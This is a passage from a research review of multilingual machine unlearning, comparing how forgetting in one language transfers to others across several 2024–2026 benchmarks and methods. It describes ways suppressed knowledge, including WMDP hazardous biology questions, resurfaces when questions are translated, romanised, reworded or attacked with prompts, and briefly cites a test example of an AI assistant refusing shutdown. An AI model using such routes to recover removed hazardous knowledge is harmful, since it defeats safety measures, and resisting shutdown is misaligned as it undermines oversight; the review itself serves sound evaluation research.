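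Another of their experiments helps explain the ranking. They asked the taught models questions in one language but told them to answer in the language the facts were taught in. On German questions about facts taught in English, Qwen scored 11 when it answered in German and 72 when it answered in English. So it could process the German questions and retrieve the facts, and failed only to express them in German.

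English questions drew out facts taught in some languages much better than facts taught in others. Telling Qwen to answer in the language a fact was taught in raised its score by 33 points for Turkish and German, 20 for Russian and 11 for Chinese, which roughly matches the ranking of how well English unlearning worked for those languages. This makes sense if English training examples can suppress a fact only as far as an English question calls it up. Across all pairs of languages, Xiang and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.50 between the gain from answering in the language of teaching and the transfer of unlearning. Their analysis of the model's layers is consistent with this explanation, since it suggests that unlearning suppresses facts rather than removing them.

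#### How firm the numbers are

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over five random draws of the two authors. Xiang and colleagues unlearned a new model for each draw but taught the facts only once, so the intervals exclude variation from teaching. Five draws also cover at most ten of the 200 authors. The gap between Turkish at −55 and Russian at −10 is far too large for these limits to matter, but smaller differences are less certain. For facts taught in English, Xiang and colleagues point out that English unlearning lowered the Russian score more than the Chinese one, by 9 ± 2 against 4 ± 5. These intervals overlap, and the scores started at only 15 and 14, which limited how much either could drop.

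The choice of model makes a bigger difference. In Gemma, English unlearning lowered scores by 60 points on facts taught in Russian and by 42 on facts taught in Chinese. Gemma also scored 86 on German questions about facts taught in English, high enough to make it a fairer test of whether such facts survive in other languages. English unlearning cut that score by 73 points. Like Lu and Koehn's 94%, this suggests that forgetting in English can carry over well to other languages when the model learned the fact only in English. It doesn't always carry over, because Skow and colleagues found that such facts often stay retrievable in other languages. The Gemma figures come from a single run and have no confidence intervals.

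Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with gradient ascent and NPO. They probably used Gemma again, since the starting scores are identical to Gemma's. English unlearning lowered the Chinese score for facts taught in Chinese by 79 points with gradient ascent and 54 with NPO, compared with 42 with DPO. Yet gradient ascent on the Chinese examples lowered the same score by only 40 points. One run per setting is not enough to tell whether this odd result would happen again.

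### Facts taught in several languages at once

Models learn many real facts in more than one language, so Xiang and colleagues also taught Qwen the same invented facts in all five languages. It then scored 92 or more in each. Unlearning in English alone lowered the score by 88 points in English, 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese.

Adding more languages to the forget set helped a great deal. With a forget set in English, Chinese and Russian, the score fell by 84 ± 8 points in German and 75 ± 15 in Turkish, though neither language was in the set. With English, German and Turkish, it fell by 63 ± 17 in Russian and 58 ± 20 in Chinese. Scores on the other authors fell by only a point or two, so general damage to the model can't explain these drops. However, the larger forget sets probably meant more training steps, which may account for some of the improvement.

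This looks like the opposite of Lu and Koehn's result with twenty languages, but Lu and Koehn chose languages in which their model had not read the fake news, and left out English. Xiang and colleagues used only source languages in which the model had learned the facts.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of this kind in *Multilingual Amnesia*. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B, an open model built for multilingual use, about TOFU's invented authors in ten languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They then made it forget two of those authors in one language at a time. They also trained a retain-only reference model, so residual access can be calculated.

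Their measure is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. After English unlearning the results were:

| Asked in | Before unlearning | Reference model | After gradient difference | Residual access | After NPO | Residual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Below zero | 0.25 | 18% |
| French | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 16% | 0.68 | 67% |
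| Indonesian | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 23% | 0.75 | 77% |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 24% | 0.68 | 70% |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.76 | 83% |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 56% | 0.81 | 87% |
| Hebrew | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 62% | 0.81 | 86% |
| Arabic | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 65% | 0.83 | 90% |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 68% | 0.86 | 94% |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 82% | 0.96 | 97% |

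In the nine held-out languages, residual access averages about 49% after gradient difference and 84% after NPO. Part of this gap exists because NPO removed less in English too. Gradient difference also did more damage, lowering the probability of correct English answers about the other authors from 0.98 to 0.74, compared with 0.96 after NPO. But this damage can't explain most of the forgetting that carried over to other languages. In French, gradient difference lowered the probability of the forgotten answers from 0.96 to 0.24, and that of answers about other authors only from 0.97 to 0.87.

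In an example from Farashah and colleagues, one of the invented authors has won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary award. After English unlearning, the model answered an English question about the author's awards with a made-up prize, the Pearl of the Persia. When asked the same question in French, it named the Prix Goncourt.

They describe the effects of unlearning as mostly confined to the language used for it. That slightly overstates the results for gradient difference, which left French, Indonesian and Korean with less than a quarter of the original gain. Korean lost more than Russian did, even though it shares neither script nor language family with English. The rule of script and family that Xiang and colleagues propose does not predict this.

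Farashah and colleagues compared transfer with several measures of distance between languages. Grammatical similarity predicted transfer best, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. That accounts for only 12% to 16% of the variation between pairs of languages, so a developer could not use grammar to decide which languages to leave untested.

They also report that forgetting in a smaller language can affect English more than the reverse. This happened with their version of gradient difference, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Unlearning in Indonesian lowered the English probability to 0.06, while unlearning in English lowered the Indonesian probability only to 0.18. With NPO, English had the slightly larger effect. Unlearning in Indonesian lowered the English probability to 0.80, and unlearning in English lowered the Indonesian probability to 0.75. Xiang and colleagues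 found that unlearning in English had the stronger effect on other languages. The direction seems to depend more on the method, and perhaps the model, than on the languages.

#### Stereotypes behaved differently

Farashah and colleagues ran a second experiment on national stereotypes, which the model had learned in pretraining. A typical question describes a person as wealthy, and the model picks their nationality from a list that includes "Unknown". Unlearning penalised the stereotyped choice and rewarded "Unknown". This time, training in English clearly carried over to the other languages, and stereotyped answers became less frequent in all ten.

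The model could improve on this test without losing any information. It only had to learn to choose "Unknown" when a question invites a stereotype, a habit that can apply to questions in any language. The habit was so broad that Farashah and colleagues had to add a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers, because otherwise the model also gave neutral replies to unrelated questions. The result therefore doesn't show that pretraining knowledge is easier to remove across languages than planted facts.

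### When a wrong-language answer passes for forgetting

All of these results depend on a person or program judging whether an answer still contains the fact. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual scoring methods can give badly wrong results for multilingual models.

Researchers invented 40 people with seven attributes each, such as a birthday, a job and a hobby, and taught the facts to several models in five languages. They then tried to erase the facts with gradient ascent and gradient difference, using only English text. Qwen2, an earlier Alibaba model, seemed to have forgotten everything except in Chinese, since its exact-match score was 0 in English, German, Korean and Russian. But the score was also at or near 0 for people the model should have remembered, which suggested that something other than forgetting had happened.

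The model was answering in Chinese. Its reply to an English question about a person's education scored zero because it shared no words with the English reference answer. Hwang and colleagues split the answers into short word sequences and identified the language of each. For questions in English, German and Russian, every sequence was in the wrong language; for Korean questions, 96% were. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers' content regardless of language, it found the forgotten fact in 36% to 64% of them, and the correct fact in at least 90% of the answers about other people.

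| Qwen2, asked in | Forgotten facts: exact match | Forgotten facts: judged on content | Other facts: exact match | Other facts: judged on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% |
| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 1% | 94% |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% |

Hwang and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Gradient ascent makes particular English words less likely. If the model can readily produce Chinese words with nearly the same meaning, it can meet the objective by stating the fact in Chinese. Llama 3.1, another multilingual model, switched to Spanish when they asked it questions in English. In each case, the model switched to whichever of the compared languages had internal representations most similar to English. Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English, hardly switched at all, and neither did Qwen2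 when it had learned the facts only in English. Unlearning in all five languages brought the confusion close to zero.

The experiment demonstrates the scoring error well, but it is too small to show how much knowledge remained. All the scores for forgotten facts are multiples of one fourteenth, so the forget set was probably two people with seven facts each, and the difference between 36% and 64% would be four answers. Some correct answers could also be guesses, because gender had only two possible values in the data, and religion and education had three each. Guessing from the lists of values, without any knowledge of the people, would get about 20% right. The remaining knowledge is therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though clearly above zero.

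Word matching can also overstate how much a model remembers. In English, Llama 2 gave an exactly correct answer for only 36% of the forgotten facts, but scored 87% on a measure of overlapping words. Every answer about a job begins "This person works as a", so an answer that names the wrong job still matches most of the words.

Xiang and colleagues used a multilingual scorer that compares meaning, which should avoid some of these errors by catching many answers in the wrong language. Human checkers, native speakers for every language except English, agreed with it on 85% of Russian and 93% of Chinese answers. In similar checks, word overlap matched human judgement only 62% to 68% of the time, and GPT-5 matched it 94% to 96% of the time. The multilingual scorer's error rate of 7% to 15% is tolerable when measuring a fall of 55 points but too high for a fall of 5.

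The probabilities in Farashah and colleagues' tables measure how likely the model is to give the correct answer in the language of the question. A model could assign a low probability to the correct French answer and still give the same fact in English. Their model did sometimes switch languages. For example, after unlearning with gradient difference in Indonesian, it answered an Indonesian question in English, although the answer was wrong. The model may therefore retain more of the erased facts than the tables show.

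### Counting facts that survive in at least one language

Developers need to know whether a model has lost the same facts in every language, and separate scores for each language don't show this. Suppose two models are each meant to forget 100 facts, and both fail half the questions in English and half in Russian, so their average scores are identical. One model has lost the same 50 facts in both languages. The other has lost a different 50 in each language, so a user who speaks both can still get all 100.

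Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose a Knowledge Persistence Score that separates such cases. It starts from the facts that the model can no longer give in a chosen base language. For each other language, it takes the share of those facts that the model still gives correctly there:

persistence(base, other) = (facts lost in the base language but still given in the other) ÷ (facts lost in the base language)

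The score is the average of these shares over the other languages, and lower is better. With English as the base and Russian as the only comparison, the first imaginary model scores 0 and the second scores 1. Hwang and colleagues check each answer by translating it into English and having GPT-4o-mini compare it with the reference, so a correct answer in the wrong language doesn't count as forgetting.

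The test set has 200 invented people and 19 questions about each, in ten languages. The models learn and unlearn the facts in eight of these languages, including English, Chinese, Russian, Tamil and Albanian. Spanish and Afrikaans appear only in the final questions, to test whether forgetting spreads to languages in which the model was never trained on the facts or trained to forget them.

By definition, the score ignores facts that the model still gives in the base language. This is a weakness, because a method that removed only two facts out of 100 would get a perfect score if it removed them in every language. Hwang and colleagues pair the score with a Knowledge Separability Score, on which that method would do badly. This second score averages each fact's results over all languages and measures how well the forgotten facts separate from the ones the model should keep. Neither score subtracts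 lucky guesses, so a retain-only reference model would still be useful.

### From planted facts to knowledge absorbed in pretraining

When Qwen keeps a fact taught in Russian after English unlearning but loses it after Russian unlearning, the only difference is the language of the forget set. The experiments therefore show that an English forget set can match the unwanted facts exactly and still fail to remove them. They give English unlearning an advantage in one respect, because Xiang and colleagues made the forget sets by directly translating everything the model had read about the two authors.

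The size of the effect may be different for facts learned in pretraining. Qwen was trained on the invented authors after pretraining, in six passes through a set of short questions and answers. A fact in the pretraining data may appear hundreds of times, in different wordings and alongside related facts. Xiang and colleagues warn that their results may not fully carry over to such knowledge, and cite recent work suggesting that facts from pretraining and from fine-tuning respond differently to unlearning. Lu and Koehn came a little closer to real conditions by using varied news articles, but they also added the information after pretraining.

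The difference could go either way. A model might store a fact it has met in many languages in a more shared form, so that forgetting it in English would affect the other languages more, or in more separate copies, so that it would affect them less. There is a hint in Xiang and colleagues' results, where learning the facts in more languages did not make forgetting in English much more effective, at least when the learning came from fine-tuning. English unlearning lowered Qwen's Chinese score by 0 ± 7 when the model had learned the facts in Chinese alone and by 8 ± 5 when it had learned them in five languages. For Russian the falls were 10 ± 3 and 19 ± 10, and for German and Turkish the falls hardly differed between the two conditions.

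The facts are also simple. An author's birthplace or a person's hobby has a short answer that is either right or wrong, while the knowledge that worries developers often consists of explanations and procedures that support one another. None of these experiments used RMU. Its effects may transfer between languages quite differently because it disrupts a model's activations instead of making particular answers less likely.

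## Larger and more realistic tests across languages

Skow and colleagues included RMU in the largest test of unlearning across languages, published in September 2026. Their benchmark covers 174 language-script pairs, 101 of them low-resource. A language written in two scripts can count twice.

### One stopping point for every method

Skow and colleagues based most of the benchmark on TOFU's invented authors and used GPT-5.2 to translate the questions and answers. They fine-tuned three small open models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B) separately in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 copies. They then applied SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately to each copy, in the language it was fine-tuned in, to produce 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from copies of Tiny Aya fine-tuned on the facts in three languages, for a total of 287. Every fine-tuned copy had its own retain-only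 reference model.

Unlearning methods are hard to compare fairly because one that wrecks a model seems to forget in every language, while one that barely changes the model seems harmless. Skow and colleagues therefore saved each model frequently during unlearning. They tested the other languages on the first saved version that had lost at least 95% of what it had gained from the forget set in the source language.

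In *μ²-Bench*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) control for damage instead. They tune each method until the model keeps about 90% of its original probability for the facts it should remember, then compare how much it has forgotten. The models learn and unlearn facts about invented people in four languages and answer questions in four others. In these held-out languages, the multilingual method LingTea left the fewest correct answers in 11 of 12 comparisons with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. These three ordinary methods therefore seem to have room for improvement even when every method is allowed to do the same amount of damage.

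### Residual access, worked through

In symbols, residual access is:

*R* = (*p*<sub>U</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>) ÷ (*p*<sub>FT</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>FT</sub> and *p*<sub>U</sub> are the probabilities of the correct answer before and after unlearning, and *p*<sub>O</sub> is its probability in the reference model. Skow and colleagues call 1 − *R* the removal.

In the ten-language experiment by Farashah and colleagues, *p*<sub>FT</sub> was 0.98 and *p*<sub>O</sub> was 0.09 for English questions. Gradient difference in three different languages had these effects on the English answers:

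| Language of unlearning | Probability afterwards | Residual access | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.32 | (0.32 − 0.09) ÷ 0.89 = 26% | 74% |
| Hindi | 0.78 | (0.78 − 0.09) ÷ 0.89 = 78% | 22% |
| English | 0.00 | (0.00 − 0.09) ÷ 0.89 = −10% | 110% |

Removal above 100% means over-suppression. The model now gives the correct answer less probability than a model never trained on the fact would, since that model would still guess some of the words correctly.

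Residual access is based on average probabilities per token, and TOFU's answers are whole sentences, so a residual access of 50% doesn't mean that the model answers half the questions. For a ten-token answer, an average of 0.9 per token gives the exact sentence a probability of about 35%, while an average of 0.5 gives it only about 0.1%. The model may still state the fact in other words, so researchers also need to read what it writes.

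### What survived in other languages

Skow and colleagues report these averages for the models that learned and unlearned the facts in a single language:

| Measure | RMU | SimNPO | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: question and answer in the source language | 100.2% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Removal: question in another language, answer in the source language | 91.1% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
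| Removal: question and answer in another language | 63.5% | 81.8% | 110.5% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removal | 18.0% | 30.0% | 71.1% |
| Access left in the worst language | 75.4% | 49.2% | 26.2% |

RMU removed the facts completely in the source language, but of the methods tested, its removal transferred least well to other languages. When both the question and the answer were in another language, removal averaged 63.5%. It reached 90% in fewer than one in five of the other languages, and in the worst one the model kept three quarters of what it had gained.

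Gradient difference has a much better average, 110.5%, but the last two rows show that more than a quarter of the other languages fell short of 90% removal. The average is misleading because removal above 100% in some languages offsets incomplete removal in others. For example, removal of 150% in one language and 71% in another would produce the same average, even though 29% of the access through the second language would remain.

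The percentages can also mislead because the facts had spread only weakly to other languages in the first place. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language the facts were taught in. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when the answer was too. Llama's gain in that last case was 0.03.

When gains are this small, small errors in probability can change residual access a lot. Skow and colleagues limited their search for the hardest languages to those in which the fine-tuned model's probability was at least 0.05 above the reference model's. At that minimum, an error of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability changes residual access by 20 percentage points, compared with about one point in the source language.

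Multiplying the average gains by the average shares left gives a rough estimate of how much probability remained after RMU. About 0.03 remained when the question and answer were both in another language (36.5% of 0.09), and about 0.04 when only the question was (8.9% of 0.47). Removing 91% of a larger gain can therefore leave as much behind as removing 63.5% of a smaller one. A developer who tests only questions and answers in the same language would miss part of what is left.

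The test is also informative for fewer than the 174 languages it covers. Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option reading test in Igbo, Malagasy and Somali, and a model that can't read a language has little to forget in it. Translation quality also limits the test. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed an automatic check that translated them back into English.

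#### The hardest languages

Some of the languages that resisted unlearning are widely spoken. For each of 70 models, Skow and colleagues identified the language with the most residual access. With RMU, it was Russian in 27 models and English in 10. With SimNPO, no language stood out, and the most frequent, Kannada, had the most residual access in only five models. Xiang and colleagues also found that most facts remained accessible in Russian after English unlearning, so a developer with time to test only one extra language could reasonably choose Russian.

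Languages that had gained the most from fine-tuning tended to lose the most during unlearning. For SimNPO, the rank correlation between a language's gain and its loss was 0.71 to 0.86 when question and answer were both translated. For RMU, it was only 0.35 to 0.74. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both quantities start from the same fine-tuned probability and a language that gained little can't lose much. The weaker correlation for RMU is more informative because it means developers can't reliably predict where RMU will work from how far a fact has spread.

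#### Facts learned in six languages

The table covers models that learned each fact in one language. Skow and colleagues also taught nine models the facts in six languages at once, always including English, and then used SimNPO on one language at a time. Using it on English worked best in eight of the nine models. It still left 64% to 77% of the original gain in the other five languages.

A language model also judged the answers that the nine models wrote in this experiment. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of the answers across the six languages still disclosed the whole fact. If almost none of the English answers did, the rate in the other five languages would be about two thirds. In a check on 192 facts, the judge agreed with a human about full disclosure 95% of the time and found slightly less of it than the human did.

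These figures are much worse than SimNPO's average of 82% removal for facts learned in one language. A fact that spread weakly from English to Swahili depends partly on what the model learned in English, while a fact the model learned directly in Swahili can persist without the English version. Hazardous knowledge that appears in pretraining data in several languages would probably be more like the directly learned fact.

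### The same question in another script or wording

Hindi is usually written in the Devanagari script but can also be written in Latin letters, so Skow and colleagues could change a question's script without translating it. They had models unlearn using questions in one script, then tested them in both, keeping the answers in Devanagari throughout.

In one example, a model was trained on romanised questions to unlearn which genre an invented author mainly writes in. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the test question was romanised, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same words were in Devanagari. Over 16 runs, unlearning suppressed answers much more strongly when the test used the same script as the unlearning, a difference equivalent to a factor of about 400 in probability for SimNPO and nearly 4,000 for RMU. In this test, the models had learned not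 to give the answer in response to a particular string of characters, but had kept most of the fact.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, found that forgetting in English carried over better to romanised Hindi than to Hindi in Devanagari, and better to Chinese in pinyin, its Latin spelling, than to Chinese in characters. This fits the idea that the spelling of an author's name partly determines whether unlearning a fact in English carries over to another language. But romanising a sentence changes the spelling of all its words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the names.

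Lizzo and Heck also found that forgetting transferred better between languages in newer models: better in Llama 4 than in Llama 3, and better in Magistral than in Mixtral. Results from small or old models may therefore make the problem look worse than it is in current ones. Most of the methods they tested still failed to carry forgetting across languages. Only their own method, which removes a set of directions from the model's weights, passed their statistical test for any pair of languages.

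Rewording a question within one language mattered less than changing its script. Skow and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite the English questions in up to 24 ways, such as changing the word order or turning a question into a request. They ranked the wordings by comparing them in pairs and counting how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability with one than with the other. After unlearning with SimNPO, questions with a changed modal verb, such as "could" or "might", ranked first in all three model families, with the higher probability in 68% of the comparisons.

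That ranking is weaker evidence about unlearning than it seems, because the same wording had won 78% of its comparisons before unlearning. It was already an easy way to ask, and its lead shrank after unlearning. Rewordings that rearrange clauses are better candidates for a gap in the forgetting because their win rate rose from 55% to 59%, though that change is small. A ranking also doesn't measure how much of the fact each wording recovers.

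Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that rewording a question had little effect on scores for forgotten facts. They unlearned each fact with one question and then asked it in three other wordings. Across six methods, scores on the forgotten facts changed by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. These scores were already close to the floor, so they could not have fallen much, but they had plenty of room to rise. Scores on facts that the models were supposed to keep were more sensitive to wording, falling by up to 20.7 points.

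### Recent events

Shao and colleagues used real events instead of invented people. They chose events from after the release of Llama 3.1, so that the model was unlikely to know about them, and paired each with a closely related event. For example, the model might have to forget facts about Hurricane Helene but keep matching facts about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic hurricane of the 2024 season. They taught the model both sets of facts in ten languages, applied each unlearning method in one language at a time, and tested the model in all ten.

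The scores below measure how closely the model's answers match the words of the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Facts to forget: source language | Facts to forget: other nine languages | Neighbouring facts: source language | Neighbouring facts: other nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
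| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues' results are the best evidence so far that unlearning in one language can reach others. All of the unlearned models scored below 0.21 in the other nine languages, so average residual access, measured against the reference model, was negative, at about −17% for NPO and −8% for SimNPO. Shao and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that forgetting was incomplete across languages, because these scores stayed above those in the source language.

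NPO and SimNPO preserved the neighbouring facts in the source language but nearly halved the scores for them in the other nine languages. This is probably because the retain examples were all in the source language, so training did nothing to preserve facts about Hurricane Milton in the others. Average accuracy on a general reading test in ten languages also fell, from 81% to 57% with NPO and 61% with SimNPO. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be damage to everything the model had recently learned in those languages.

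The two benchmarks probably disagree because Skow and colleagues stopped unlearning as soon as the model's results in the source language came close to the reference model's, while Shao and colleagues went well past that point. Shao and colleagues also tried to remove half of what the model had just learned, compared with a tenth in the TOFU experiments. A developer could reduce the knowledge left in other languages by continuing to unlearn, but testing only on an English retain set would not show what else the model had lost.

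Results also vary widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. With gradient difference, unlearning in English left a score of 0.009 on Bengali questions, but unlearning in Bengali left 0.52 on English ones. Shao and colleagues also tried to make a model forget something in one language and keep it in the rest, but all six methods failed because the model forgot it in the other languages too. Current methods give developers little control over how far forgetting spreads, whether they want it to reach every language or stay in one.

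These facts are real, but the model still learned them through fine-tuning on short questions and answers, so they are no closer to knowledge from pretraining than TOFU's facts are.

### News documents with human translations

Skow and colleagues also built a test from 100 news documents translated by people. The full set covers English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. In the larger benchmark, a poor machine translation could make a fact look forgotten, and human translation removes that doubt. The documents are also ordinary journalism rather than profiles written to a template.

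The published results show only the benefit of COVER, a method for choosing which languages to unlearn in. That benefit was much smaller on the news documents than on TOFU's invented authors. Compared with the average over all possible choices of three languages, COVER lowered residual access in the held-out languages by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen on the news documents, and by 7.8% to 27.3% on TOFU.

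The benefit was smaller, but more knowledge seems to have survived. For Tiny Aya, the 6.1% reduction amounted to 4.60 points of residual access, so the level before the reduction must have been about 4.60 ÷ 0.061, or 75%. For Qwen, 2.31 points and 2.6% imply a level of about 89%. In the TOFU experiments that also used three source languages, the corresponding averages ranged from 25% to 54%. Unlearning in some languages thus seems to have carried over to the others less well for news text than for invented facts.

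The task may explain part of this. The researchers gave the model the beginning or middle of a document and measured how likely it was to continue with the original text. A news story and its translation report the same events but share few words, so training a model not to continue the English text does little to make it less likely to continue the Russian one. Testing the model with questions about the events might give a different result. The figures also come from only two training runs per model.

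### School chemistry as a stand-in

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) used multiple-choice questions from a translated exam to make models forget high-school chemistry but keep history and law. Chemistry at this level is harmless, but it is closer to the knowledge that worries developers because it consists of connected ideas rather than separate biographical details.

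A pilot experiment used RMU on Llama 3.1 with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and tested German, French, Hindi and Italian as held-out languages. Changing a layer near the start of the model cut chemistry accuracy from 86% to 2% in English and from 68% to 0% in German. It also cut accuracy in history and law, from 84% to 63% in English and from 58% to 1% in German. When a layer near the end was changed instead, accuracy changed little in any language.

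A model that had only forgotten chemistry would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Scores of 0% to 2% show that the model had stopped answering properly, and in German this happened on history questions too. The low German chemistry score is therefore poor evidence that the model had forgotten chemistry. With a layer in between, the researchers report near-complete forgetting across languages and little loss elsewhere, so the choice of layer may matter as much as the choice of languages.

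### Translated tests of hazardous knowledge

Few researchers have translated questions about hazardous subjects. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the WMDP biology questions, using versions of Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3. They reworded the questions in several ways and translated them into languages including German, Korean and Farsi.

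Seven of the methods, including RMU, worked however the researchers presented the questions. Accuracy stayed between about 24% and 35%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr model on the English questions. Only Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) failed. One kind of altered prompt raised its accuracy to 57.3%, so most of the knowledge was still there. Translation did not cause this failure, because ELM scored only 28% to 36% on translated questions.

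The translated results may overstate how well unlearning carries over to other languages, because Jang and colleagues don't report how the original models did on the translated questions. None of the three model families they used is strongly multilingual. After RMU, for example, Zephyr scored 29.5% in Korean. If the original model had scored 60% in Korean, only about 13% of its advantage over guessing would remain. If the original had scored 30%, about 90% would remain, and unlearning would have changed almost nothing. Four of the seven methods that held up also lowered the model's general ability, which may account for some of their apparent success.

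Two later papers that introduce new unlearning methods include small checks with translated questions, and the results differ. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model unlearned with NPO answered an English question from the WMDP biology test with meaningless characters but revealed the knowledge when the question was in Spanish. This is a single example, but it shows that the failure seen with invented facts can also occur with knowledge from pretraining. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the biology questions stayed near the guessing level in Chinese, Spanish and Russian after unlearning with the paper's own method.

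No dedicated study seems to have tested a strongly multilingual model on translated WMDP questions before and after English-only unlearning and compared the change in each language. It would need the original model's score in every language to show how much there was to forget. It would also need translated questions on ordinary biology, because a model that could no longer handle any biology in Korean would also score 25% on the hazardous questions, the score expected from guessing.

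## Whether a model stores a fact once or once per language

The best argument for relying on an English forget set is that a multilingual model may store each fact only once, in a form shared by all its languages. If so, English and Russian questions about where a novelist was born would both draw on the same stored fact, and the model would put the answer into English or Russian words only at the end. Erasing that single copy would erase the fact in every language, so nobody would need to find or write Russian examples. Storing a fact once would also take far less of the model's capacity than keeping a separate copy for each of ten languages.

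The argument holds only if the model stores one copy of a fact and unlearning in English changes that copy rather than the steps that turn it into English words. Researchers have tested the first condition by tracing facts back to training data, and the second by measuring what unlearning changes inside the model.

### Tracing facts back to their language

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, studied mBERT, a small, older model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. They gave it sentences with a missing word and recorded which neurons (individual computing units) responded unusually strongly. For a sentence about where William Pitt the Younger worked, the English and German versions activated similar neurons, as did the Indonesian and Malay versions, but the two pairs differed from each other. The model seemed to represent this one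 fact in at least two ways.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the 50 most active neurons for the same fact in different languages. The average overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both top-50 lists divided by the number in either, was 0.24, or about 19 shared neurons out of 50. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without knowing the overlap between unrelated facts.

They also searched each language's Wikipedia for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. If mBERT knew a fact in Albanian but Albanian Wikipedia had no such passage, the knowledge might have come from another language. Often, though, mBERT could have guessed the answer from the question. Some questions contained the answer, as in the fact that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, and others asked for the native language of a person whose name suggested it. A few facts could not be explained this way, such as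 which network first broadcast the series *Crime & Punishment*. So some facts probably do cross between languages, but not many.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, ran a similar test on OLMo-7B, a newer model whose training data is public, using 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The more documents in a given language mentioned a fact's subject and answer together, the more likely the model was to recall the fact in that language, with a correlation of 0.93 between recall and the logarithm of the document count. This suggests that the model learns facts directly from text in each language, although a fact that is common on Russian pages is usually common on English ones too.

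There were many exceptions. The model knew 330 facts in Russian and 296 in Chinese that were rare in those languages, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to transfer from English. But "rare" meant fewer than 370 documents in Russian, 502 in Chinese and 3,485 in Arabic, so the model could have learned many of these facts directly. Many also concerned continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so the model could have guessed them. The number of facts that transferred from English is probably much lower.

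### English documents and answers in other languages

Influence functions trace an answer to its training data more directly, by estimating how much an extra copy of a training passage would change the probability of that answer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers found the ten English passages that most influenced an English answer, translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish, and measured the same passages' influence on the translated answer. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

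This is some of the best evidence that larger models share more between languages, but it covers only two examples. In one of them, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, which is closer to an attitude than a fact. The test also ran in only one direction, from English passages to Korean and Turkish answers.

Another result from the same work makes it look less likely that a model stores a fact only once. The researchers invented a country, the Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. A training sentence that named the office before the man strongly influenced the answer to a question about who held the office. The same content in reverse order had much less influence, and what remained came from the name alone. If a model can't readily use a fact in reverse order even within English, it may not store that fact in a single neutral form. Influence functions are approximations,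 though, and may miss some of what a model learns over a full training run.

*How do languages influence each other?* (Choenni, Garrette and Shutova, 2023) traced models' predictions in several languages to the examples used for fine-tuning. The models relied on examples from other languages as well as from the test language, and relied on the other languages more as training went on. This shows that English isn't the only language that influences others. But learning a task from examples in many languages is different from remembering a fact that appeared in only one.

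### Removing and planting facts during pretraining

Two experiments from September 2026 controlled the text a model was trained on in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They made several versions of the Persian text, each with different material on 500 facts removed, and tested the resulting models on Persian multiple-choice questions with five similar options.

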